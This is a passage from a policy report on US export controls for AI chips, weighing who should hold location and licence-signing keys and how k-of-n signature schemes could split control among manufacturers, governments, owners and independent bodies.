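| Landmark-server keys | Whoever runs the servers | A landmark must be "trusted", but the text names no operator |

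Under another of the amendment's rules of construction, the Act would not direct Commerce to mandate location mechanisms that require physical changes to hardware. This reinforces Nvidia's position, because a location check would then have to use what chips already contain. Nvidia's chips contain identity keys that Nvidia certified and firmware that Nvidia signed. Commerce could run its own landmark servers and time the replies, but it would still need Nvidia's certificates to know that a genuine chip had answered.

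The Act would therefore give the government more information without giving it direct control over the chips. To stop a particular data centre, officials would have to persuade or compel Nvidia to act, or use ordinary penalties. A breach of the Act would count as a breach of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main US export-control statute, and carry the same penalties.

### Is tracking feasible, and what would it cost?

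The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review's reporting. When the sponsors introduced the bill, they claimed that the necessary technology already existed.

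Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him the company could do what the bill asked. He said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The claim therefore rests on Foster's recollection, and he has an interest in the bill.

Nvidia's public conduct is better evidence. Nvidia requires customers to install a location tool and advertises the tool to government auditors, so it can hardly maintain that tracking chips is impossible. But Fleet Intelligence works with operators who have agreed to run it, often because they want more chips. Catching an owner who is trying to deceive the verifier is much harder, and stricter delay tests produce more false alarms. The association's objection therefore has some force against a system that must catch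 determined cheats, but much less against basic tracking of cooperative customers. The June text also weakens the objection, because companies could use audits where the technical methods did not work.

Supporters also make a commercial argument. Cotton's bill states that better detection of smuggling could allow more flexible export controls, with larger and faster shipments to more countries. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that a country exporting such chips needs confidence that they won't end up with the Chinese military. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had already called on the government to explore location verification, as Transformer reported.

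According to Infobae, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded in September 2026 that a system in which chips signal their position would cost less than the Act's other options, site inspections and sworn company statements. MIT Technology Review judged the signalling system the hardest of the three to evade.

IAPS estimates that landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. If they served only the 100,000 GPUs now in Fleet Intelligence, that would be $25 to $125 per GPU per year. The cost per chip would fall as more chips joined, because they could share the same servers, whereas each new data centre would need its own inspection visits. These figures exclude the cost of following up false alarms, which could be considerable if many compliant chips failed the test.

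### Foster's plan for operating licences

The Chip Security Act would help officials locate a chip smuggled into China but would give them no way to disable it. To close that gap, Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027, Infobae reports. The bill would require licences to operate advanced processors, and each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting.

This would move US policy from verification to enforcement. It would also require a licence-signing key, which no version of the Chip Security Act does. The plan as reported leaves open who would sign the licences, how long each would last, and whether chips already in use would need them. The kill-switch clause would not legally block the plan, because Congress can order in a later law what it declined to order in an earlier one.

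Foster's party takes control of the House in January 2027, which improves his chances of a hearing. He has said that the Nvidia scandal increased his colleagues' support for verifying chips' locations. That support may not extend to switching chips off, though. Backers of the bill that the Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved had promised that it would not affect how chips function.

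## Should the manufacturer, the government, the owner or an independent body hold them?

Foster's plan, as reported, does not specify who would sign its operating licences, and most people who have proposed such licences are vague about this too. In 2024 CNAS wrote that a chip's licence key could come from "the manufacturer (or a regulator)". O'Gara and colleagues list the issuing of licences as an open question, more of policy than of engineering. Petrie assumes a regulator, and a few papers favour an international body. Hardly anyone has argued in print that the manufacturer alone should hold the licence key, or that chip owners should. Any comparison therefore has to rely on how each candidate behaves in its existing role.

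Five questions are useful for comparing possible keyholders: whether they can keep the key secret, whether they gain from misusing it, who can compel them, who they answer to, and whether they would carry on unchanged under a new administration.

| Test | Manufacturer (Nvidia) | Commerce's export bureau | Chip's owner | Independent body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can it keep a key secret? | It has the most experience | It would have to build or borrow the skill | Yes, if secrecy protects the owner | Only with enough money and staff |
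| Does it gain from misuse? | Yes, commercially | Its leaders could gain bargaining power | Yes, if the key serves an export check | Less than the others |
| Who can compel it? | The US government, by order or through export licences | The president and the Commerce Secretary | The government of the country where it operates | The state that hosts it |
| To whom does it answer? | Shareholders | The president, Congress and the courts | Its own shareholders and customers | Whoever its founding law or treaty names |
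| Same after a change of administration? | Same company, though its policy may follow the government's | New leaders and often new rules | Yes | Only if a new government cannot replace its leaders or cut its budget |

### The manufacturer

Nvidia already holds the root and firmware-signing keys, and any transfer would create another opportunity to steal them. Besides storing the keys safely, the holder has to understand what a firmware update does before approving it, and few people outside Nvidia can judge that while the company keeps so much of its code closed. Nvidia also has a strong commercial reason to be careful, because a leak would damage customers' confidence in every chip it sells.

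The manufacturer's independence is much weaker. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20, an AI chip for the Chinese market. Nvidia estimated the resulting charges at up to $5.5 billion, according to TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025). By July the government had promised to lift the restriction. An administration with that much leverage may be able to get the manufacturer to sign with its keys without a court order.

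The government might be able to use the system without holding the keys. In *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, an essay on the politics of chip tracking, Kellerman thinks that US officials could easily subpoena location data from exporters, and that in wartime they could plausibly direct the companies to disable chips. He concedes that disabling them would be harder than it sounds.

Nvidia's ties to Washington also became closer in November 2026. According to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*, the board heard from senior US officials before reinstating Huang, and said their input gave it confidence that his return posed no national security risk. A foreign customer could reasonably doubt that Nvidia would refuse an important request from the US government, though this doesn't mean the government controls the company.

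Nvidia could also misuse a licence key for its own purposes. O'Gara and colleagues point out that some customers have bought large numbers of its gaming GPUs and linked them together to train AI, in breach of Nvidia's terms of service. On-chip controls would let the company enforce those terms itself and stop customers from using its cheaper products in place of its expensive ones. Nvidia might call this ordinary contract enforcement, but a customer whose chips stopped working would disagree, especially if no other supplier had comparable chips.

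### The Commerce Department's export bureau

O'Gara and colleagues argue that government bodies are better placed than companies to pursue safety without commercial pressure. The Bureau of Industry and Security sells no chips, and it already decides who may receive controlled ones. It also has to explain itself in public. In a letter of 29 July, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, gave the Commerce Department, which includes the bureau, two weeks to answer questions about staffing, delays and dropped rules (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). Nvidia's customers have no equivalent way to question how the company uses its keys. But Warren was asking for information, and a letter like hers would not restart a data centre whose licence the bureau had refused to renew.

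The bureau is also small. GAO, the audit agency of Congress, counted 585 funded positions there in fiscal 2024 and found no long-term workforce plan. *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg investigation carried by Transport Topics in April 2026, reported that the number of employees had fallen by 101, or 19%, since 2024, which implies a staff of about 430. The shortage may be temporary, since the bureau hoped to add 100 people by July. *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (Torres, 2026) reports that the bureau asked for $450 million for fiscal 2027, compared with the $235 million enacted for fiscal 2026. But Bloomberg found that most of the new money Congress provided for 2026 was for enforcement jobs, not for the office that handles licences.

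Delays matter far more for an operating licence than for an export licence, because the owner is already using the chips. Warren's letter gives an average processing time of 62 days for export applications in 2025, up from 38 in 2023. In the earlier example of 10,000 chips with 90-day licences, the owner asked for renewal on day 80. If the bureau took as long to review renewals, even an approval would arrive on day 142, after the chips had stood idle for 52 days. To avoid a gap, the owner would have to apply by day 28.

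The bureau would probably have to automate routine renewals. At one licence per chip every 90 days, the 100,000 GPUs in Fleet Intelligence would need about 400,000 licences a year, compared with the 30,500 export licences the bureau processed in 2025. Software can easily sign that many licences, but deciding which owners should get them is harder. With automatic renewals, a single change to the list of approved owners could stop many chips.

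Bloomberg's reporting on how the bureau now works makes this a serious concern. Several anonymous sources said that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge, insisted on being able to veto nearly every export licence and had a computer system that let him block any of them. His predecessors rarely looked at individual applications. Another person familiar with the bureau denied that closer control had caused the licensing backlog, and blamed it partly on a government shutdown and a fall in applications. The White House defended a "hands-on approach". Whatever caused the delays, a licence-signing key in the same office would extend the under secretary's control from chips awaiting export to chips already in use abroad.

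The bureau does worst on continuity. Ten of the 12 most senior posts in its licensing and rule-making arm had changed hands since the start of 2025. Nine of the officials who left the senior ranks had served for at least a decade under presidents of both parties. Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported the departures early, including that of Matt Borman, the agency's longtime expert on controls for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military applications. A person familiar with the bureau told Bloomberg that many of those who left were disgruntled and did not want to change how they worked.

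The department also dropped the Biden administration's framework for chip exports, and later suspended its own rule on subsidiaries of blacklisted companies as part of a trade truce with China. Elections are supposed to change policy, so this is not in itself a sign of abuse. But if the department held a licence-signing key, new leaders would inherit it and could change how it is used without breaking any rule.

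### The chip's owner

If each owner held the keys to its own chips, a stolen key would affect only one company, and no government could stop a whole country's chips by pressuring one office. A company also has little reason to shut down its own data centre. Nvidia comes closest to arguing publicly for owner-held keys. It accepts tools such as remote wiping on phones because the user controls them.

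Owner control fails for export checks because the owner is the party being checked. An owner who could sign operating licences would keep approving its own. An owner who could read a chip's device identity key could fake the chip's location, so O'Gara and colleagues say location checks require keys that the chip's owner cannot read.

Many owners are honest, and some would welcome a way to prove it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points to buyers in countries that the United States restricts mainly because it fears that chips sold there will end up in China. These buyers might want to show that they are complying with their export licences. They don't need to hold the key to do so, because it can stay sealed in the chip while the owner decides when the chip answers a challenge. A regulator can then decide how to treat a refusal.

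### An independent body

An independent keyholder would not share the manufacturer's interest in selling chips or the government's interest in winning trade negotiations. Most published proposals are international. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* raises the idea of an international regulator issuing operating licences. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests an agreement among the states that make the most advanced chips. These states could require location checks and remote enforcement in every new chip, so that diverted chips would lose the signal they need to run.

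*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that manufacturers might prefer this to a set of conflicting national rules, and identifies adoption, not engineering, as the main obstacle. It proposes that development banks or dedicated funds pay for early trials of governed chips in public services such as national health systems. That would help create demand for the chips, but the keyholder would still need its own budget.

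Independence is also hard to preserve once states have to carry out the decisions. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, a council convened under the G7, the OECD or the United Nations sets the terms for chip exports, while national agencies issue or deny the export licences. If governments copied that arrangement for operating licences, national agencies, including the American bureau, could end up holding the signing keys.

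An international body also depends on its members' continued interest. The *Global Regime* proposal is modeled on the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which states coordinate controls on dual-use goods. Warren asks in her letter whether the export bureau still sends representatives to Wassenaar. Several people told Bloomberg that the bureau's office for working with allies on export controls was completely vacant.

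A domestic body would be easier to set up but closer to the president, who might try to remove its leaders. Either kind would need legal authority that Nvidia had to respect, engineers who could run a signing service, and money that a displeased government could not withhold. No existing organisation has all of these for AI chips, so the independent body does well on the five tests partly because it is a design being compared with three real institutions.

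### China's questions for Nvidia

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor security risks" in its H20 chip and submit supporting documents. It cited China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. According to TRT World, the regulator also pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips. Cotton's bill was less than three months old and had not passed either chamber, so a proposal was enough to cause Nvidia trouble in a large market.

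As a second reason, the regulator cited American AI experts as saying that Nvidia's technologies for tracking and remote shutdown were "already mature", according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*. In the quoted statement, the regulator named no expert, described no test of an H20, and blurred the difference between what engineers could build and what the chip contained. Estimating a chip's location was feasible by then, but Ansari's survey still classed remote disablement as a research problem in April 2026.

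The regulator's worry about dependence was better founded. Nvidia signs the firmware for its chips, so a Chinese owner who installs an update has to trust the company and, indirectly, the government that licenses its exports.

Within two weeks, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that Chinese authorities had sent notices discouraging companies from using the H20, especially for government and national security work. That emphasis suggests security was one motive, though probably not the only one, because Beijing also wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips.

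### Nvidia's case against built-in controls

Nvidia told the Associated Press that it has no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control" its chips (Fortune, 2025). It then expanded on its position in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. GPUs run in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars, so a fault in a built-in kill switch, or an attack on it, could harm people who have nothing to do with export controls. Nvidia calls such switches single points of failure and a gift to hackers, and compares them to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. It also cites the Clipper chip, a failed US attempt in the 1990s to give the government access to encrypted communications.

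The Center for Cybersecurity Policy made a related argument against the 2025 version of the Chip Security Act. Because American and allied customers would use the same chips, someone who found a flaw in the tracking mechanism might locate military or other sensitive systems. Older chips might keep the flaw for years. The group also feared that the bill would lead to a mandatory kill switch, but the House amendment of June 2026 makes that less likely.

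Supporters reply that these controls don't require hidden monitoring or insecure backdoors. CNAS argues that on-chip governance can instead work through verification and operating licences. In December 2025, Republic World's *Nvidia Reportedly Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling* cited unnamed software experts who believed Nvidia could verify locations without making its products less secure.

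The reply is fairly convincing for location checks, since a chip can sign a challenge without accepting commands. It is only partly convincing for operating licences that expire. In Nvidia's comparison, the dealer would have no remote control, but the driver would need a new permit from the dealer every few months. A hacker would have no remote stop command to steal, but could stop every chip that depended on the licensing office by keeping the office offline for long enough.

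Nvidia's position is also less clear-cut than its slogan. In its blog post, Nvidia approves of software that customers run with their knowledge and consent. Republic World described the location feature as an optional update, but Nvidia now requires it of some overseas cloud companies. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* reports that requirement alongside an earlier company statement, "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products." The two are compatible because operators know when they install Fleet Intelligence, but their consent means less if they need Nvidia's chips to stay in business.

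### Concerns in allied states

The evidence about how allies would react comes mostly from commentators and advocacy groups rather than allied governments. Castro, in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*, expects that even close allies would resist giving Washington, or a chipmaker acting for it, the power to shut down their computing. He notes that US officials have raised the same fear about Chinese equipment, including port cranes and internet-connected cars. He argues that Americans should not expect other countries to accept a US off-switch if they would not accept a foreign one themselves.

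Kellerman compares AI chips to the F-35, an American fighter jet that many allies fly. He reports that the jet has no kill switch, despite rumours, but that it relies on maintenance, software updates and intelligence that the United States could withhold. By the same reasoning, removing the licence-signing key from a chip design would not fully reassure an ally, because Nvidia would still control the firmware.

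Castro and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy warn that buyers could turn to other suppliers. Switching would take time. Kellerman cites estimates that Nvidia has between 70% and 95% of the market for AI chip design. The European Union wants to make 20% of the world's chips by 2030, but he cites a forecast of only 11.7%. Allied buyers may dislike American control for years before they can do much about it, though that dislike would give them a reason to pay for alternatives.

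Supporters think many foreign buyers would gain from better tracking, because it would let Washington loosen its controls. O'Gara and colleagues suggest, more cautiously, that it could at least make the controls less likely to spread to more countries. The argument has become more pressing in Southeast Asia. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia stopped shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand after the Commerce Department tightened its rules in November 2026. A Malaysian cloud company might well accept tracking if it couldn't get chips otherwise.

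A Japanese or British buyer has less to gain. The person familiar with the export bureau told Bloomberg that semiconductors bound for allied countries need a licence only if they could be used in missiles or the buyer is on a US blacklist, so a new control would add a risk for most allied buyers without removing a restriction. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* accepts that the United States could enforce its own export rules without foreign trust in the mechanism, but expects openness about how it works to help sales. CNAS also recommended talks with Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, whose companies are essential to making the chips.

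### Different keys suit different holders

Owner control makes the most sense for keys that protect data. A bank that rents GPUs from a cloud company can encrypt its files and release the decryption key only after the machine passes attestation. Fortanix, which sells software for this, describes a system that checks the processor and the GPU through their manufacturers' services before it releases any keys. If the bank is careless with its key, it mainly harms itself and its customers, and export officials don't need a copy. The owner of the data should hold the key, and often does not own the chip. Confidential computing is useful partly because it can protect the bank's files from the cloud company.

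A device identity key should stay sealed in its chip, where neither the owner nor the government can read it. The manufacturer is the most natural holder of the root key that certifies it, because it knows which chips it made. A different party can check the attestation evidence. In *TrustMee* (2026), a design for checking attestations, the hardware vendor signs the code that examines the evidence, the verifier's operator signs the result with another key, and the relying party decides whether to accept it. An export bureau could therefore choose an independent verifier without taking any key from Nvidia. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) cautions that attestation moves the need for trust to the vendor's endorsements and the verifier's independence rather than removing it.

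Running landmark servers would be a good first job for an independent body. It requires no knowledge of Nvidia's chip designs, and IAPS estimates that the servers would cost little compared with the export bureau's budget. As long as the chips only report their location, a dishonest operator could not shut down a data centre.

It is hard to take firmware signing away from the manufacturer, because a slow or inexpert signer would leave security flaws unpatched. However, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says the designer could abuse its usual authority to sign updates, and suggests that others need a secure way to revoke the key. Revocation would limit the damage from a bad signer, but honest owners would also go without firmware updates until someone approved a new key.

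Every possible holder of the licence-signing key has drawbacks. An owner would be approving its own licences, and an independent body would first have to be created. A government that wanted licences soon would probably choose between Nvidia and its own export bureau. A president who wanted to stop a particular customer's chips could instruct the bureau to do it, but might have to persuade Nvidia, using the company's export licences as leverage.

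## Can control be split so that no single party can act alone?

If every possible holder of the licence-signing key has drawbacks, a designer can still split control among several of them. Under k-of-n approval, a chip accepts an instruction only if at least k of n named keyholders have signed it. A president who wanted to stop one customer's chips would then need several bodies to agree, some of them perhaps abroad. The same rule can apply to firmware updates, which are where a single signer has the most power today.

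Several proposals would require more than one party's approval. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) suggests requiring signed messages from N of M "governors". In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, the chips for a large training run would start only once all parties had approved the workload. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) specifies how the check would work. Its design, flexHEG, adds a small security processor, called a "guarantee processor", to each AI chip. The processor enforces rules on what the chip may do and accepts new rules only with enough signatures.

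### Counting the signatures

The guarantee processor stores the number k and a table of authorised keyholders with their public keys. When an update arrives with a bundle of signatures, it goes through these steps:

1. It computes a hash of the update. Every signature has to match this hash, so approval of one version does not carry over to an altered one.
2. It takes the first signature and looks up the signer. If the signer is not in the table, it ignores the signature.
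3. If it has already counted that keyholder, it ignores the signature too. Otherwise one keyholder could sign five times.
4. It checks the signature against the keyholder's public key and the hash. If the signature is valid, it adds the keyholder to the count.
5. It moves on to the next signature. It accepts the update as soon as the count reaches k, and rejects it if the signatures run out first.

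Checking that at least k keyholders have signed takes less than a page of code, and the cryptography is routine. Protecting that rule from changes is harder. Petrie and Aarne's proposal lets an update change the table of keyholders or the value of k, so five signers could approve an update that lets one of them act alone from then on. The code that counts signatures must also be stored where no single party can rewrite it. If it were part of Nvidia's ordinary firmware, for example, Nvidia could remove it in the next update.

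Whoever builds the guarantee processor could also build in a way around the count. For blocs of states that distrust each other, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests two processors, one from each bloc, with the device locking if their outputs differ. Both blocs would still have to trust the sealed enclosure around the processors, and putting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's might make that possible. Petrie and Aarne point out that such duplication might let a single compromised processor sabotage the chip.

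Signatures also leave a partial record. Anyone with a copy of an update can prove who signed it, but proving that a keyholder did not sign something is much harder and would probably take evidence from every device that contains the keyholder's private key. Five keyholders could therefore secretly approve special firmware for one customer, and the public might never find out.

### One key in several pieces

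Another way to share control is to split a single key into shares. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for this in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 7. A dealer draws the line *y* = 7 + 3*x* and gives three people one point each from (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two of them can redraw the line and recover the key by finding where it crosses the vertical axis. One person learns nothing, because a line through a single point could cross the axis anywhere. Real schemes use enormous numbers and a special kind of arithmetic, and for a five-of-seven rule they replace the line with a curve that can only be redrawn from at least five points.

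However, the shareholders have to put the key back together to sign, and whoever controls the computer they use could copy it and sign alone from then on. Threshold signatures avoid this problem. Each shareholder computes part of a signature, and the parts combine into one ordinary signature without anyone assembling the key.

Threshold signatures are convenient for chips because each chip needs to store only one public key and check one signature. This could matter for Petrie's embedded off-switch, which has thousands of separate checking circuits. Ansari estimates that each circuit has about 40,000 transistors. Each would need more space to store seven public keys than one.

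If one signing key is split into shares, the chip can't distinguish a signature made by five people holding shares from one made by someone who kept a copy of the whole key. The signature usually doesn't reveal who took part, either. If each keyholder has a separate key, outsiders can see how many keyholders signed and which ones. That visibility seems worth some extra circuitry if the worry is misuse by a later government.

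### Five signatures out of seven

A calculation with invented numbers shows what a threshold can achieve. Suppose that there are seven keyholders, that an update needs five signatures, and that each keyholder independently has a 10% chance of giving in to pressure to sign a bad update. The chance that at least five give in is

21 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9² + 7 × 0.1⁶ × 0.9 + 0.1⁷ ≈ 0.00018,

or about 0.018%. With a single keyholder it would be 10%.

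The same rule lets any three keyholders block a good update. If each also has an independent 10% chance of refusing to sign a good update, or of being out of reach when it is needed, the update fails about 2.6% of the time. Other thresholds shift the balance:

| Signatures needed, out of seven | Chance that a bad update passes | Chance that a good update fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 0.00001% |
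| 4 | 0.27% | 0.27% |
| 5 | 0.018% | 2.6% |
| 6 | 0.0006% | 15% |
| 7 | 0.00001% | 52% |

These results depend heavily on the keyholders being independent. If five of the seven must obey the same government, a bad update passes whenever that government orders it, and the risk returns to 10%. If the government controls four, it also needs one of the other three, and the risk is 2.7%. If it controls three, the risk falls to 0.5%, but it can still block any update. A five-of-seven system meant to restrain governments should therefore give none of them more than two keys. Even with two keys under one government, the risk is about 0.09%, five times the figure for full independence.

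The number of keyholders is a poor measure of their independence. On a five-member panel of the Commerce, Defense and Energy departments, Nvidia and an American cloud company, the president would direct three members and have leverage over Nvidia. A shared crisis could also lead keyholders with no common superior to act together. At the start of a war, several allied governments might sign a restriction that they would all have refused a month earlier.

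### Different thresholds for different acts

A high signature threshold makes it hard to add a restriction but easier to stop a chip by withholding its licence. If a renewal needs k signatures out of n, any n − k + 1 signers can stop the chip by refusing to sign.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests protecting against abuse by letting a chip run on a licence from any one of several states, so that disabling anyone's chips would in effect take a consensus. With five states, all five would have to refuse before a chip stopped. If the chip instead needed licences from all five, any one state could disable it. Assuming, for illustration, that each state independently has a 10% chance of refusing, the chip would stop 0.001% of the time under the first rule and 41% of the time under the second.

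The drawback of this protection is that any one of the five states could also keep any chip running. If China were among them, it could license chips that smugglers had brought into China, and the system would be useless for US export controls. A thief would also need only one state's key to license chips. Petrie's earlier suggestion that several regulators sign each licence deals with theft, but if all of them must sign, each can stop chips by refusing. A three-of-five rule would be a compromise, since it would take three states either to stop a chip or to keep it running.

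Petrie and Aarne propose varying the threshold for updates too. A change to the whole system might need a supermajority, while a smaller majority could adjust a setting within a fixed range. Extending their idea to licences gives something like this:

| Act | Signatures | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Renew a licence on unchanged terms | Few | A small group should not be able to stop chips by doing nothing |
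| Adjust a limit within an agreed range | A majority | The range caps the possible harm |
| Add a restriction or a reporting duty | A large majority | This is how a later government would widen the system |
| Change the keyholders or the thresholds | The most | Otherwise a group could lower the other thresholds first |

The chip must be able to distinguish these acts. It can easily check that a number in a settings file is within its permitted range, but it can't easily determine whether new code is a security fix or a hidden restriction. Any change to the code, even an urgent repair, would therefore need the large majority, and owners would sometimes wait longer for a patch.

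Licences can also force firmware updates. In Petrie and Aarne's design, each licence can set a minimum firmware version, and a chip with older firmware stops working. If a few signatures were enough to raise that minimum, the people who renew licences would decide how soon every owner had to accept a new restriction. Raising the minimum should probably require as many signatures as approving the update itself.

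### Approvers, votes and expiry dates

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* discusses who should sign updates if chips around the world follow a common set of rules. In the basic version of the scheme, every member of a small group of "approvers", made up of major states or blocs, must sign each update. The manufacturer would put the approvers' public keys into the guarantee processor during assembly. Each approver's veto makes it hard to use the rules for one country's political ends. But the approver least worried about a risk can block any rule against it, and agreement takes longer as the group grows. Smaller states, which might otherwise have little reason to join, could share one approver's seat.

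The alternative is a vote that needs a majority or supermajority. States could have different numbers of votes, and even large companies might negotiate a vote for themselves. This stops one state from holding up everyone else, but the others could also act together against it, for instance by slowing a type of chip that it uses more than they do. A major state would therefore probably demand enough votes to block an update. The report gives this number as n − k, where n is the total number of votes and k is the threshold, but blocking takes one more. With seven votes and a threshold of five, two refusals still leave five signatures, so a veto takes three. If every major state gets enough votes to block, the voting system would work much like the system of approvers.

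Both versions rely on compulsory updates, so that no state can quietly keep its chips on the old rules. The first firmware releases might expire after only a month so that engineers can fix bugs quickly, and later ones would last longer. A chip with expired firmware locks down, unless the designers have given it a baseline ruleset of uses that it always allows.

Expiry dates and vetoes are a dangerous combination. If the approvers can't agree on the next update, every chip locks when the current one runs out, and any approver can demand concessions in return for its signature. The report's answer is to let a smaller group extend the life of the existing rules. It is hard to choose the size of that group:

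- If one approver can grant an extension, nobody can hold the system hostage. But an approver could publicly sign stricter rules and then secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. A chip running on the extension would have no way of knowing that a newer version existed.
- If a majority has to agree, secret extensions are harder. But with three approvers a majority is two, so any two of them could refuse an extension in order to extract something from the third.

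Attestation would reveal a secret extension on any chip the other states could check. But a cheating state could still hide some of its chips in a secret data centre and claim they had gone missing in transit. Each approver could also keep its private key in a tamper-resistant device that numbers everything it signs and will not sign two conflicting versions for the same period, but nobody has yet worked out the details.

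### When one state escapes the rules

The worst case for shared control is that a state finds a way around the rules on its own chips, then vetoes any change to the rules. In a hypothetical case, states A, B and C must all sign every firmware update, and their current firmware expires on day 90. On day 10, A discovers a flaw that lets it bypass the limits on its own chips. B and C find out on day 60 and prepare an update that would loosen the limits on their chips to keep up, but A refuses to sign it.

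If two signatures are enough for an extension, B and C can keep their chips running after day 90, but only under the old limits. If all three are required, A can also refuse the extension, and B's and C's chips will lock while A's keep working. B and C would then have to break the protections on their own chips or build new ones, and either would take time.

A two-of-three rule for updates would let B and C act without A, but it would also let them act against A when A had done nothing wrong, so A might never have joined on those terms. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* accepts that the mere possibility of such a one-sided escape could make common rules unacceptable to important states, and concludes that an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable. If the chips only report what they are doing, B and C can stop complying as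 soon as they catch A cheating, without anyone else's signature.

### The internet's root key

Multiparty control of AI chips is untested. Ansari found no prototype of a system in which several parties must approve a training run, and classified the idea as speculative. Open questions include how to choose the signatories and what happens when one doesn't respond. Some proposals would require several jurisdictions to agree before anyone could disable a chip, but nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail. Evidence on whether shared control works has to come from other fields.

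The best-known example protects the domain name system, the internet directory that turns website names into numerical addresses. A root key at the top of the directory lets computers detect forged entries. ICANN, a California non-profit, keeps this key in tamper-resistant devices at one site in California and another in Virginia. About four times a year, it holds a key ceremony in which staff use the root key to approve the working keys for the coming months. They follow a published script, and ICANN streams the ceremony online.

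ICANN's original 2010 arrangement used both kinds of splitting. Each site had seven volunteers from the internet's technical community in many countries. At least three had to attend and unlock the boxes that held the smartcards for the signing device. The root key stayed whole inside the device. For the backup copy, ICANN gave shares of the recovery key to seven other volunteers, any five of whom could restore it.

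The ceremonies have worked for more than 15 years, but keeping enough people and equipment available has been difficult at times. In February 2020 a faulty lock on a safe delayed a ceremony by several days. Two months later the pandemic kept the volunteers from travelling, so several of them sent their keys to ICANN. Its staff ran the ceremony while others watched remotely, and signed enough material for nine months instead of the usual three. This was a sensible response to an emergency, but it meant that, with everyone's consent, one organisation held keys that were supposed to be split among several people.

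For AI chips, a ceremony like this would make it much harder for a keyholder's staff to misuse a key in secret. It would offer less protection against a government. The volunteers check that the staff follow the script but have no say in policy. Both sites are in the United States, so a US court order could reach the equipment and the organisation that runs it, wherever the volunteers live.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

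*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) cites permissive action links as a precedent for requiring several parties to approve a training run. These locks prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. The United States began fitting them in the early 1960s, partly because it had stationed weapons in Europe alongside allied forces and wanted to ensure that nobody there could use them without American permission.

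The locks on nuclear weapons are a good precedent for separating possession from permission, since the soldiers who guard a weapon cannot use it until a higher authority releases the code. The operator of a foreign data centre would be in much the same position if its chips needed an American licence to run. But the locks do not divide the permission itself, because the US president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons.

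Ansari compares multiparty control to a different nuclear safeguard, the two-person rule, which requires two people to act together. This rule is closer to k-of-n approval and works well against a single rogue officer. But both officers obey the same chain of command, like the five keyholders who answer to one government, so the rule does little to restrain the person at the top.

### A chip that needs its owner's signature

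The closest working design for split control in computer hardware is Caliptra, an open-source security block that manufacturers can build into data-centre chips, including GPUs. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specification requires both the manufacturer and the chip's owner to sign the block's firmware, so neither can approve it alone.

A companion CHIPS Alliance document describes the check the block runs when the chip starts. The block compares the manufacturer's public keys with a fingerprint in the chip's fuses, and the owner's public keys with a second stored fingerprint. It then verifies both parties' signatures on the same header, which contains a hash that leads to the rest of the firmware. Each party signs once with a conventional method and once with a method meant to withstand quantum computers, so a valid package carries four signatures. The block rejects the package if any check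 fails.

The owner's veto is weaker than the manufacturer's. Chipmakers do not have to store a fingerprint of the owner's key in fuses. Without it, the block takes the owner's key from the firmware package, so someone with the manufacturer's private key could apparently supply a new "owner" key along with new firmware. Attestation would reveal the change to anyone who checked, but the chip would still start. The double signature also covers only the block's own firmware. In the simpler of Caliptra's two modes, the block records and reports the other firmware on the chip but does not control updates to it, so the owner of a GPU with Caliptra could still have no say over most of the code it runs.

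Where the owner has a veto, refusing an update leaves the chip working. If an update to a running chip fails the check, the Caliptra block keeps using its existing firmware. In the flexHEG design, by contrast, a chip that receives neither a new update nor an extension eventually locks. An allied buyer who feared what a later US government might add would therefore much prefer Caliptra's version. But a smuggler could use the same veto to refuse a location check, so an export bureau is unlikely to let owners veto the firmware that enforces its rules.

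## How could a later administration turn the system to another purpose?

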